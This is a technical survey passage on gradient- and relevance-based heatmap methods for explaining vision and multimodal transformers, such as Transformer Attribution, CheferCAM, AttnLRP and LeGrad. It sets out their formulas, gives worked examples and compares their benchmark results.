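Transformer Attribution needs one forward pass, the attention gradients, and a relevance pass with the rules above. The relevance pass produces a table $R^{l,h}$ for every head, with one entry for each attention weight. The method then computes

$$\bar A^l = I + \frac1H\sum_h\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{l,h}}\odot R^{l,h}\Big)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar A^L\bar A^{L-1}\cdots\bar A^1.$$

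Within each head, the method multiplies each relevance entry by the matching entry of the attention gradient ($\odot$) and sets negative products to zero ($+$). As in rollout, it then averages the heads, adds the identity matrix for the skip connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers to get $C$. The heatmap is the class token's row of $C$, excluding the class token's own entry.

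Suppose a layer has two heads. For one pair of tokens, head 1 has a relevance of 0.03 and a gradient of 0.5, so its product is 0.015. Head 2 has a relevance of 0.04 and a gradient of −0.2, so its product is −0.008, which is set to zero. The average is 0.0075, whereas averaging before removing negatives would have given 0.0035. Removing negatives first keeps an unhelpful head from cancelling a helpful one.

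Transformer Attribution seems to meet both objections to rollout, because its gradient depends on the class and it removes negative products. The class dependence appears in the masking test, where Transformer Attribution scored 54.16 for the predicted class and 55.04 for the true class, while partial LRP scored the same for both.

The method handles signs less reliably. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that multiplying a relevance by a gradient gives something close to a squared relevance. If relevance were the attention weight $A$ times its gradient $g$, multiplying by the gradient again would give $A g^2$, which is never negative, so an attention weight that lowers the score would count as support for the class. The method separates positive from negative evidence only where relevance and gradient have different signs.

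### The value of multiplying layers

Chefer and colleagues removed parts of the method and repeated their tests on the base vision transformer:

| Variant | mIoU | Average precision | Most important pixels removed first (lower is better) | Least important pixels removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.95 | 86.03 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Last layer only | 59.93 | 85.25 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
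| Attention weights in place of their gradient | 59.88 | 85.66 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| One layer near the input only | 39.06 | 73.63 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

Adding the other eleven layers to the last one raised mIoU by only two points. Replacing raw attention with relevance times gradient in the last layer alone raised it by more than 13 points, from 46.4. Chefer and colleagues also attribute most of their method's advantage to combining relevance and gradient.

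The algebra suggests why multiplication might add so little. Write $E^l$ for the part of $\bar A^l$ other than the identity. For two layers,

$$(I+E^2)(I+E^1) = I + E^2 + E^1 + E^2E^1.$$

If the rows of $E^1$ and $E^2$ each sum to much less than one, the last term is negligible and the product is nearly a plain sum of the layers. This approximation does not hold for rollout, because its attention term has the same total weight as the identity. The ablation did not test adding the layers, so it cannot separate the benefit of using more layers from that of multiplying them.

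Removing the gradient also lowers the score by only two points, but the gradient matters more than this drop suggests, because class-agnostic maps can score well on this segmentation test too. The table has no version without relevance. Chefer et al. later found that they could drop LRP altogether, which led to CheferCAM.

### Repairing LRP for transformers

Other researchers kept relevance propagation and looked for better rules. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradients in a transformer misjudge an input's contribution. Layer normalisation divides a token by its own spread, so doubling every entry leaves the result unchanged. Gradient times input, summed over the token, is therefore almost exactly zero, and nearly all the relevance disappears at that step. Ali and colleagues pass relevance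 through the normalisation unchanged. They also treat the attention map as a constant, so relevance travels only through the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied such rules only inside the attention blocks and not in the MLP blocks.

AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, again propagates relevance through the attention weights. It splits the product's relevance equally between the weights and the values, which removes the doubling. A separate rule carries relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. For vision transformers, AttnLRP also applies the gamma rule in linear layers, which favours positive contributions and reduces noise.

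Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by the area between two masking curves, one for removing the least important parts first and one for removing the most important first. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored 6.19, CheferCAM 2.60 and rollout 1.31. Most of AttnLRP's gain came from the gamma rule. Adding that rule to the method of Ali and colleagues raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, so the new attention rules account for at most the remaining 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues excluded Transformer Attribution because they found its relevance rules numerically unstable in preliminary experiments.

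Chefer and Wolf later co-authored *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), which argues that all earlier LRP rules for transformers overlook the position vectors and that conservation fails as a result.

### Changing the gradient instead

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) applies similar repairs to the ordinary backward pass, so any gradient method can use them and the network's output does not change. In the backward pass, it treats the attention map, the divisor in layer normalisation and the gate inside the activation function as constants. Where a layer multiplies two learned branches, LibraGrad halves the gradient of each. Gradient times input, plus the corresponding terms for the network's bias parameters, then adds up exactly to the score. Without these changes, the average discrepancy over seven models was 11.0.

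Averaged over six models, with SigLIP left out, CheferCAM's average precision in segmentation rose from 56.4 to 64.0. On the largest CLIP encoder it rose from 55.9 to 76.2, but on EVA2-S, another vision transformer, it rose only from 42.3 to 44.3. A random map scores 37.7 on EVA2-S. The CLIP result comes from a version fine-tuned as an ImageNet classifier, so it does not measure how well the method explains text prompts.

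The corrected gradients also helped simpler methods. FullGrad+ sums gradient times activation over all layers, plus the bias terms, and does not use attention maps. With LibraGrad it averaged 70.6 on the same six models, higher than the corrected CheferCAM. Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformers may not need specialised heatmap methods once the gradient is sound. When they removed one correction at a time on EVA2-S, layer normalisation mattered most in the masking tests. Leaving it uncorrected lowered the score from 71.7 to 49.9, while leaving attention uncorrected lowered it to 65.2.

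### Adding layers instead of multiplying them

An earlier paper with the same first author tested the step that the ablation of Transformer Attribution had left out. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, observed that multiplying many small numbers can leave a map of almost nothing but zeros. With one attribution method on ViT-Base, the resulting maps did worse than random ones. SkipPLUS runs a given heatmap method from each layer in the second half of the network to the output and adds the maps:

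$$M = \sum_{l=m}^{L-1} M^{(l)}, \qquad m = \lceil L/2\rceil,$$

where $M^{(l)}$ is the map that the method produces when it starts from the tokens at layer $l$, counting from zero. The first half drops out because its maps were noisy.

The best combination was DecompX with SkipPLUS. DecompX splits every token into contributions from the inputs and follows them forward. The combination beat all the other methods, including CheferCAM, on both image datasets and all three models, except in the pixel-insertion tests on EVA Large, where it was competitive. The comparison with CheferCAM changes both the underlying method and the way layers are combined, so it does not show that addition alone caused the improvement. CheferCAM's values did not vanish on any of the models, which fits the algebra above, since the identity terms keep a sum of the layers inside the product.

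### Splitting relevance at the skip connection

GradSkip, by Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, replaces the fixed treatment of the skip connection with a share $\beta^l$ that depends on the image:

$$R^{l-1} = \beta^l\,(W^l)^\top R^l + (1-\beta^l)\,R^l.$$

Here $R^l$ holds one relevance value per patch, and $W^l$ is a weighted average of the heads' attention maps. A head gets more weight if it attends to tokens with large gradients and if it concentrates on few tokens. The share $\beta^l$ compares gradient times activation at a block's output with the same quantity at its input.

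Buratti and colleagues report large gains for GradSkip over Transformer Attribution. On ViT-Base, the difference between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.45 for GradSkip and 0.29 for Transformer Attribution, and the hottest point fell on the object in 86.8 per cent of images, compared with 76.8 per cent. GradSkip needed less than a fifth of the computation. On SegFormer, a segmentation network, GradSkip's mIoU was 0.371, compared with 0.147. The SegFormer test puts Transformer Attribution at a disadvantage because the method takes its map from the class token's row, and SegFormer has no class token.

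GradSkip uses absolute values of gradients and activations, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it, as in rollout. If a block leaves its input unchanged, $\beta^l$ is one half, although the paper intends such blocks to pass nearly all relevance through the skip connection. The method also discards the class token and starts from the gradients of the last layer's patch tokens. In a standard vision transformer those gradients are zero, so the published ViT-Base results must come from a somewhat different calculation. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the class token may lose useful information.

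Their experiments also disagree with the AttnLRP paper. On ViT-Base, with removed pixels set to the mean colour, AttnLRP and Transformer Attribution tied at 0.29, and AttnLRP's hottest point fell on the object in only 48.4 per cent of images. In the LibraGrad paper's deletion test on ImageNet, AttnLRP scored 38.5 and CheferCAM 58.2, where higher is better. The gamma rule may explain part of the disagreement. Achtibat and colleagues say vision transformers need a tuned gamma value, and in their own test the older LRP method without the rule was no better than CheferCAM.

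## CheferCAM, which weights attention by its gradient

CheferCAM is a simplified form of Transformer Attribution. It replaces the older method's relevance value with the attention weight itself, so it needs only the attention maps and their gradients. Chefer, Gur and Wolf published it in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), three months after Transformer Attribution, along with extra rules for models in which image and text attend to each other.

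The March 2021 paper gives the method no short name, and later papers use several. Zhao and colleagues call it GAME; Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, call it Bi-Modal; and *Task-Related Token Compression in Multimodal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective* (2025) calls it GAE. "CheferCAM" usually means this method, but some papers use the name for Transformer Attribution, the relevance method that Chefer and colleagues posted in December 2020. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, cite the March paper for CheferCAM in the main text and the December paper in the appendix, next to a formula that belongs to the March method. Readers can tell the methods apart by their formulas, because CheferCAM multiplies the gradient by the attention map, while Transformer Attribution multiplies it by a table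 of relevance values.

### From attention maps to a heatmap

CheferCAM runs the image through the network once, keeps every attention map, and makes one backward pass from the target score $s$ to get the attention gradients. For each layer it then computes

$$\bar A^l = \frac1H\sum_h\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{l,h}}\odot A^{l,h}\Big)^{+}.$$

It multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages the heads. A table $R$, with one entry for each pair of tokens, collects the results. It starts as the identity matrix, because before the first layer each token contains only its own information. From the first layer to the last, the method updates it by

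$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A^l R.$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of the final $R$, without the class token's own entry. The final $R$ equals $(I+\bar A^L)\cdots(I+\bar A^1)$, the same product as in Transformer Attribution.

The product of an attention weight and its gradient estimates how much the score would fall if that weight were removed. If the weight is 0.3 and the gradient is 0.2, the score would fall by about 0.06, provided it is close to linear and the other weights stay fixed. Attention weights are never negative, so the product has the same sign as the gradient. CheferCAM therefore avoids the squared gradient that Achtibat and colleagues criticised in Transformer Attribution, which could make negative evidence look like support.

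Take a network with two layers, one head, a class token and two patches. Suppose that in layer 1 the positive products are 0.04 from the class token to patch 1 and 0.06 from patch 1 to patch 2. After that layer, the class token's row of $R$ is (1, 0.04, 0) and patch 1's row is (0, 1, 0.06). In layer 2, the class token has products of 0.06 for patch 1 and 0.10 for patch 2. The update adds

$$0.06\,(0,\,1,\,0.06) + 0.10\,(0,\,0,\,1) = (0,\,0.06,\,0.1036),$$

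so patch 1 ends with 0.10 and patch 2 with about 0.104. The indirect route, from patch 2 through patch 1 to the class token, contributes only 0.0036. With products this small, the result is close to a plain sum over the layers.

CheferCAM also avoids the averaging fault in the attention version of Grad-CAM. It keeps a separate gradient for every attention weight, so the background's gradients do not affect the object's value.

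### Running it on CLIP's two encoders

CLIP has no attention between its image and text encoders, which are connected only through the cosine similarity of their output vectors. One backward pass from that similarity gives the attention gradients in both encoders, and CheferCAM then runs separately in each. In the image encoder, the class token's row of $R$ gives the heatmap. In the text encoder, the end-of-text token plays the same role, and its row gives one score per word. The prompt affects the image heatmap only through the gradients.

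An online walkthrough, *Generic Attention-model Explainability* (2022), applies the procedure to one photograph. The prompts "a bald man", "a rocket in space" and "a man" get scaled similarities of 22.7, 16.1 and 23.4, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 33, 0.04 and 67 per cent. To explain "a bald man", the code takes the gradient of that prompt's score before the softmax, so the map does not depend on the other two prompts. The encoder uses 49 patches and a class token, and the final row becomes a 7 by 7 grid, which the code enlarges to the size of the image.

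Implementations for CLIP may leave out most of the layers. The walkthrough selects the last one. Towhee, an open-source machine-learning library, has a separate start layer for each encoder and sets both to 11 by default, which in a 12-layer encoder counted from zero is the last layer. The matrix product then has a single factor, and the heatmap reduces to

$$M_j = \frac1H\sum_h\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{L,h}_{0j}}\,A^{L,h}_{0j}\Big)^{+}.$$

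Results for "CheferCAM on CLIP" can therefore come from one layer or from twelve, so a paper has to state the start layer for others to reproduce its maps.

### When image and text attend to each other

Other models mix image and text inside the network. VisualBERT puts image and text tokens into one sequence and uses ordinary self-attention, so the update above works unchanged, with a single $R$ covering all the tokens. LXMERT keeps image and text in separate streams and links them by cross-attention, where the queries come from one stream and the keys and values from the other. Chefer and colleagues use four relevance matrices for this case. With $t$ for text and $v$ for image, $R^{tt}$ and $R^{vv}$ record relevance within each stream and start as identity matrices. $R^{tv}$ records the relevance of image tokens to text tokens, and $R^{vt}$ records the reverse. Both start at zero because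 neither stream yet contains anything from the other.

A self-attention layer among the text tokens changes two of the matrices:

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A^{tt}R^{tt}, \qquad R^{tv} \leftarrow R^{tv} + \bar A^{tt}R^{tv}.$$

The second update is needed because a text token that already contains image information passes that information to other text tokens that attend to it.

Cross-attention needs a normalisation first. Products of weights and gradients are small, so next to the ones on the diagonal of $R^{tt}$, the effect of earlier mixing would almost disappear. The method removes the identity, divides each row by its sum and adds the identity back:

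$$\hat R = R - I, \qquad \tilde R_{mn} = \frac{\hat R_{mn}}{\sum_k \hat R_{mk}} + I_{mn}.$$

For example, if the first of two tokens has the row (0.02, 0.06) after subtraction, division gives (0.25, 0.75), and adding the identity gives (1.25, 0.75). A token's original content and the information it has absorbed now each have a total weight of one. When text tokens attend to image tokens, the updates are

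$$R^{tv} \leftarrow R^{tv} + (\tilde R^{tt})^{\top}\bar A^{tv}\tilde R^{vv}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A^{tv}R^{vt}.$$

In the first update, the right-hand factor passes relevance from an image token to the other image tokens mixed into it. The left-hand factor gives each text token a share of the image relevance of the text tokens that contain information from it. The second update accounts for text information that had already entered the image stream and now returns to the text stream. The same rules apply with image and text swapped. LXMERT's class token belongs to the text stream, so its row of $R^{tt}$ scores the words and its row of $R^{tv}$ scores the image regions.

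DETR, an object detector, has an encoder for the image and a decoder with one query for each possible object. Information flows only from encoder to decoder, so one cross-modal matrix is enough. Each query's row in this matrix gives the heatmap for the object that the query detected.

### The 2021 experiments and the end of LRP

On the base vision transformer, Chefer and colleagues repeated the ImageNet masking tests from their earlier paper. When they explained the true class and removed the least important pixels first, CheferCAM scored 55.67 and Transformer Attribution 55.04, where higher is better. When they removed the most important pixels first, CheferCAM scored 16.72 and Transformer Attribution 16.04, where lower is better. Transformer Attribution uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which requires a custom version of every layer, while CheferCAM needs only a few lines of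 code to capture the attention maps and their gradients. Because the scores were so close, Chefer and colleagues judged LRP unnecessary.

The tests on LXMERT and VisualBERT used 10,000 random validation samples from VQA, a dataset of questions about images. Chefer and colleagues removed tokens from either the image or the text step by step, in order of relevance, while leaving the other input intact, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The results for LXMERT include a version of CheferCAM that adds LRP back.

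| Method on LXMERT | Image, least important first (higher is better) | Image, most important first (lower is better) | Text, least important first (higher is better) | Text, most important first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheferCAM | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| CheferCAM with LRP | 62.41 | 51.10 | 48.25 | 21.68 |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 |
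| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| Grad-CAM (attention heads) | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |

Adding LRP did not improve any of the four scores. On text, where self-attention dominates, CheferCAM and Transformer Attribution were almost equal. On images, CheferCAM was ahead by less than two points. All the methods scored within a narrow range on images, partly because the model can often answer from the question alone, which keeps accuracy well above zero even without an image. LXMERT also receives only 36 image regions chosen by a detector, so the image test shows how well a method ranks a few boxes but not how well it draws a fine-grained map. On VisualBERT, which uses only self-attention, CheferCAM and Transformer Attribution were again close overall, but CheferCAM was well ahead in the text test.

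The gap was wider on DETR. Chefer and colleagues used an automatic threshold to turn each detection's heatmap into a mask, then scored the masks on 5,000 images from the COCO dataset. CheferCAM reached an AP of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. DETR's own boxes scored 51.8. AP here is the usual object-detection score, which counts whole masks as right or wrong, not the pixel-ranking score used elsewhere for heatmaps.

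These masks were poor in absolute terms. The researchers lowered the minimum overlap for a correct mask from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects. They report that, with a stricter minimum, the other methods did only slightly better than chance and CheferCAM did two to three times better than chance. Transformer Attribution had no rules for cross-attention, so their version used only the last cross-attention map. The result supports tracking relevance through the encoder and decoder, but it is weak evidence of how well Transformer Attribution works on the models it was designed for.

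Removing parts of the method confirmed that tracking relevance mattered in DETR. When each update replaced the old relevance instead of adding to it, AP fell from 13.1 to 0.1. Leaving out the row normalisation lowered AP to 11.7, and leaving the self-attention matrices out of the cross-attention rule lowered it to 11.5. On LXMERT's image tests, removing the normalisation worsened one score from 63.24 to 62.49 and improved the other, where lower is better, from 51.10 to 50.60.

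### Sparse attention, sparse maps

CheferCAM multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, so a patch that receives almost no attention gets almost no heat, however strongly the score would respond to more attention there. For example, if a head gives a background token a weight of 0.9 with a gradient of 0.01, and an object patch a weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 0.5, the products are 0.009 and 0.0005. The background token appears 18 times hotter, although the same increase in attention would raise the score 50 times as much at the object patch.

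Zhao and colleagues think this probably explains the confusing maps that the method produced on CLIP, whose attention is very sparse. The method picked out important words in captions, but the image regions it highlighted did not correspond well to those words. They present these examples to promote their own method, but the mechanism follows directly from the formula. The products in the example are correct as estimates of what each token contributed through that head. The map misleads if a reader assumes that a token's contribution comes from its position in the image. That assumption is unsafe for the background tokens that attract much of CLIP's attention.

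Multiplying by the gradient can also add raw attention to the map. Within a head, the gradient of $A_{ij}$ is $g\cdot v_j$, where $g$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the head's output for token $i$ and $v_j$ is token $j$'s value vector. If all the value vectors share a component $b$, such as the layer's learned bias, every gradient in the row includes the same amount $g\cdot b$. The attention weights add up to one, so $b$ reaches the output in full however the head distributes its attention, and no patch deserves credit for it. But CheferCAM multiplies each gradient by its attention weight, so each product includes $A_{ij}\,(g\cdot b)$. When $g\cdot b$ is positive, this term adds a scaled copy of the row's attention weights to the map. When it is negative, it can make the products for useful patches negative, and CheferCAM discards them.

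### One target score for each generated word

Models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL describe images and answer questions in sentences. An image encoder produces visual tokens, and a language model processes them with the prompt and the text generated so far to output the next text token, which may be a word or part of one. The target score for each generated token is its logit at that step, so a ten-word caption needs at least ten backward passes, each producing a separate heatmap.

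When CheferCAM is applied to a model that generates text, the last token replaces the class token, because the model predicts the next word from the last token's final vector. *DEX-AR* computes a new $R$ for each generated word, takes the last token's row and keeps the entries for the visual tokens. Summing these maps over all the words gives one map for the whole answer. The 2021 method removes negative values before combining the heads, but the *DEX-AR* formula sums the heads first, so an unhelpful head can cancel a helpful one. $R$ starts at the language model's input, so it omits the mixing of patches inside the image encoder.

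Other adaptations keep the product of attention and gradient but change the target or the way maps are combined:

- *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) uses the cross-entropy loss at selected output positions instead of the logit. This loss includes the softmax, so the gradient also depends on the competing words.
- *GLIMPSE* (2025) weights heads and layers by their estimated importance, then combines the words' maps according to how closely each word relates to the image and prompt and how confident the model was.
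- *Task-Related Token Compression in Multimodal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective* applies the rules at each generation step to judge which visual tokens matter to the answer.

Masking tests also need to change, because a model may write a different sentence once part of the image is gone. Li and colleagues therefore consider such tests invalid and score maps only against object masks. *DEX-AR* avoids this by fixing the answer in advance and measuring how much its probability falls as the hottest pixels are removed.

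CheferCAM scored about the same as raw attention on this test. On ImageNet images, where higher scores are better, it scored 2.06 on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 2.17 for raw attention, and 11.15 on BakLLaVA, compared with 11.47. Both methods scored 1.71 on PaliGemma, and CheferCAM was slightly ahead on Florence-2, at 0.81 compared with 0.78. DEX-AR scored highest on all four models. It uses attention gradients without multiplying them by attention, and gives more weight to heads whose largest gradient on a visual token exceeds their largest gradient on a text token.

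The segmentation results on LLaVA-1.5 are consistent with CheferCAM's maps being sparse. Their overlap with the object masks was 21.0 per cent at the best threshold for each map, but only 1.6 per cent on a soft version of the measure, which uses the heat values directly and penalises maps with few hot points. DEX-AR scored 36.3 and 17.7 per cent on the same two measures. Most of CheferCAM's heat was also misplaced, with only 17 per cent of the total falling on the objects. CheferCAM took 6.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 for DEX-AR, probably because it updates a table of all token pairs in every layer for each word, while DEX-AR needs only one row.

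### Heat left over from earlier words

Text generation adds a source of error that a classifier does not have. In an example from Li and colleagues, the map for "fork" in a caption also highlights the area that an ordinary map highlights for the earlier word "plate". Across random pairs of word maps from Qwen2-VL-2B, they found that words more closely related in the text had more similar heatmaps. They attribute this to interference from earlier words and propose Token Activation Map (TAM) to remove it.

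TAM starts from a similarity map. It multiplies each visual token's final vector by the output weights of the word being explained and keeps positive values. It makes the same kind of map for every word in the prompt and every earlier word in the answer, then averages these maps, giving more weight to words that are closely related to the current one. Earlier copies of the same word get a weight of zero. With $M$ for the current word's map and $E$ for this average, TAM computes

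$$M' = \big(M - cE\big)^{+}, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_j M_jE_j}{\sum_j E_j^2},$$

where $c$ is the least-squares fit of $E$ to $M$. For instance, if "fork" has the map (4, 3, 0) and the average for earlier words is (2, 0, 0), then $c = 2$ and only the second position keeps its heat, with the value 3. TAM also smooths each 3 by 3 neighbourhood to suppress isolated bright points, before it removes negative values.

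On COCO captions, this raised the overlap between maps and named objects in Qwen2-VL-2B from 21.2 to 27.4 per cent. Subtracting the earlier words without the smoothing filter raised it only to 22.4, so most of the gain depended on the filter. The subtraction mattered more for words such as "is" and "and", for which Li and colleagues count an empty map as correct. Subtraction alone raised that score from 51.9 to 69.0. Their combined measure for both kinds of word rose by 5.5 to 11.0 points on seven models. Their comparison did not include CheferCAM, but raw attention reached 8.2 per cent on objects and AttnLRP 9.9.

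These scores measure agreement with object masks, not faithfulness. A plate may make the model more likely to write "fork", in which case heat on the plate is correct and subtracting it improves the score but removes real evidence. TAM also uses the last layer's outputs for the visual tokens. The model doesn't use those outputs to predict the next word, so TAM has the same weakness as similarity maps in CLIP.

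### Selecting heads for each word

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, select a few attention heads for every word instead of averaging them all. They want to know how far a word's score would fall if a head could no longer attend to certain visual tokens. Running the model again for each head would take too long, so they estimate the drop from the attention weights $A_j$ and gradients $G_j$ in the last token's row. For a set $B$ of blocked tokens, the estimate is

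$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in B} A_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j\in B}A_j}, \qquad \bar G = \sum_k A_kG_k.$$

Subtracting the weighted average $\bar G$ accounts for the attention that moves to the remaining tokens when some are blocked. It also cancels any amount that all the gradients share, including the $g\cdot b$ that CheferCAM leaves in its map. The estimates ranked heads almost exactly as real blocking did, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.999 on every model.

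WISH measures these effects at each head's own layer by applying the model's output weights to the intermediate vector. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it selected 71 of 1,024 heads. The heatmap combines the positive gradients of the selected heads without multiplying them by attention. Using all heads with a positive score instead lowered average object overlap across six models from 36.6 to 26.5 per cent. Averaging over every head, as CheferCAM does, may therefore dilute the useful ones in a large language model, although this experiment did not test CheferCAM.

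The comparison in *WISH* includes CheferCAM on recent models. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where higher is better in every column:

| Method | Hottest pixels removed, ImageNet | Hottest pixels removed, PASCAL VOC | Object overlap, PASCAL VOC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.18 | 1.19 | 14.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 1.24 | 12.8 |
| CheferCAM | 0.44 | 1.11 | 6.6 |
| DEX-AR | 0.68 | 1.54 | 14.0 |
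| TAM | 0.62 | 1.67 | 21.8 |
| WISH | 1.03 | 1.99 | 30.0 |

CheferCAM beat raw attention in the ImageNet test, where the target is a single class name, but lost to it on five of the six models in the PASCAL VOC test. It had the best score of all seven methods on GLM-4.6V-Flash when Wahba and colleagues restored pixels to blurred images for question answering. They wrote their own version of CheferCAM for these models, so details such as the handling of negative heads may have affected its scores.

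They also tested TAM's assumption that function words should have empty maps. In captions naming at least two objects, they masked the regions highlighted for a function word such as "a" and measured the probability of the noun that followed. For every method, this lowered the probability more on average than masking the regions for function words attached to other objects. The difference was 0.32 for CheferCAM and 0.52 for WISH. Their function words include numerals such as "three", which depend on the image, so the average may overstate the effect for articles. If the effect holds for articles too, a model that writes "a" before "horse" is already using the region that contains the horse, and a score that rewards empty maps for such words penalises a faithful heatmap.

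## LeGrad, which uses the attention gradient itself

LeGrad drops the attention weight from CheferCAM's product and uses only the gradient. Its heatmap highlights a patch if more attention to it would raise the score, regardless of how much attention the patch received. Bousselham and colleagues posted the method in April 2024 and presented it at the ICCV computer vision conference in October 2025.

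In the earlier example of sparse attention, CheferCAM made a background token 18 times hotter than an object patch. LeGrad uses only the gradients, which are 0.01 for the background token and 0.5 for the object patch, so it makes the object patch 50 times hotter than the background token.

CheferCAM differentiates the model's final score with respect to every attention map and multiplies the results across layers, while LeGrad computes a separate score for each layer and averages the resulting maps.

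### From layer scores to a heatmap

After each layer $l$, LeGrad averages the tokens and compares the result with the class or text vector $w$:

$$\bar z^l = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n} z^l_i, \qquad s^l = \bar z^l\cdot w.$$

In CLIP, the average has to go through the projection into the shared space before the comparison. LeGrad then differentiates $s^l$ with respect to the attention map of the same layer and computes

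$$E^l_j = \frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\Big(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^{l,h}_{ij}}\Big)^{+}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,n.$$

The ReLU, written $+$, sets negative gradients to zero. The sums average over the heads and over all query rows $i$, whereas CheferCAM reads only the class token's row at the end. Starting at $j = 1$ drops the class token's column. Finally, LeGrad averages the layers and rescales the result so that the coldest patch is 0 and the hottest is 1:

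$$\bar E_j = \frac1L\sum_l E^l_j, \qquad M_j = \frac{\bar E_j - \min_k \bar E_k}{\max_k \bar E_k - \min_k \bar E_k}.$$

Suppose a layer has one head, a class token and two patches, with the attention gradients

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.4 & -0.2\\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.3\\ 0.1 & 0.3 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the ReLU, the columns for patches 1 and 2 average 0.3 and 0.1. If another layer gives 0.1 and 0.2, the averages over both layers are 0.20 and 0.15, and rescaling turns them into 1 and 0. Patch 2 gets heat in the first layer even though its three gradients add up to zero, because the ReLU comes before the averaging.

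The rescaling also stretches a difference of 0.05 over the full range. A prompt for an object that isn't in the image still produces a map whose hottest patch is 1, so the colours cannot show whether the prompt fits the image.

### Class token or all tokens

The paper's equations average all tokens to form the layer score, but its discussion describes information gathering in the class token. Whether the score uses all tokens or only the class token affects what the heatmap explains. CLIP compares only the class token with the text, and the class token makes up about 0.5% of an average over 197 tokens. At the last layer, an averaged score therefore mostly measures how well the text matches patch outputs that CLIP discards. If the score used only the class token, the last layer's score would be the model's actual score, and only one row of that layer's attention gradient would be nonzero.

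LeGrad most likely uses a layer score that averages the class token and all patch tokens, in line with its equations. The clearest evidence is a related paper with the same lead author, *MaskInversion* (Bousselham, Chaybouti and colleagues, 2024), which uses LeGrad with such a score. The public demo and the package's usage instructions do not show how LeGrad computes the layer scores, because both pass an image and a text vector to a wrapper that computes them internally.

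The demo also uses different settings from the published experiments. It enlarges images to 448 pixels, which gives ViT-B/16 a 28 by 28 patch grid, while the experiments used 224 pixels and a 14 by 14 grid. The demo code defines a layer index of −2 but never passes it to the wrapper, so the wrapper's default determines which layers are used. Anyone comparing LeGrad maps from the demo with published scores needs to check both settings.

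### Encoders with an attentional pooler

For encoders with a pooler, such as SigLIP, LeGrad applies the trained pooler to the tokens of every layer, not only the last. The layer score is the dot product of that layer's pooled vector with $w$. LeGrad differentiates this score with respect to the pooler's attention map for that layer instead of the encoder's self-attention map. The pooler has a single query, so there are no rows to average, and its map has no class-token column to drop.

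The adaptation is simple, but SigLIP learned the pooler's query, key and value matrices only for last-layer tokens. Tokens from earlier layers may have different scales and encode different features. The calculation also omits the encoder's own attention maps, so the heatmap shows how the pooler would respond to more weight on each patch's features, but not how the encoder moved information between patches.

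CheferCAM also needed adapting for the comparison. Bousselham and colleagues treated the pooler as a decoder and applied Chefer and colleagues' rules for the object detector DETR. They left out the skip-connection term because the pooler has no skip connection. LeGrad localised objects much better than the other methods on SigLIP, but its overlap score was only about half its score on a CLIP model of the same size. On SigLIP, every method they tried, including LeGrad, also highlighted background regions regardless of the prompt.

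### The effect of ReLU and layer scores

Bousselham and colleagues removed the ReLU and the layer scores separately and repeated the ImageNet masking tests on two CLIP encoders. When they removed the layer scores, they used only the last layer's features.

| ReLU | Layer scores | ViT-L/14, least important first (higher is better) | ViT-L/14, most important first (lower is better) | ViT-H/14, least important first (higher is better) | ViT-H/14, most important first (lower is better) |
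|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 47.81 | 20.80 | 57.57 | 21.73 |
| Yes | No | 49.32 | 19.95 | 59.55 | 19.50 |
| No | Yes | 52.01 | 16.80 | 60.28 | 18.26 |
| Yes | Yes | 54.48 | 15.23 | 61.72 | 18.26 |

On ViT-L/14, layer scores alone raised the result of the first test by 4.2 points, the ReLU alone raised it by 1.5, and the two together raised it by 6.7. On the larger ViT-H/14, adding the ReLU to the layer scores made no difference when the most important pixels were removed first.

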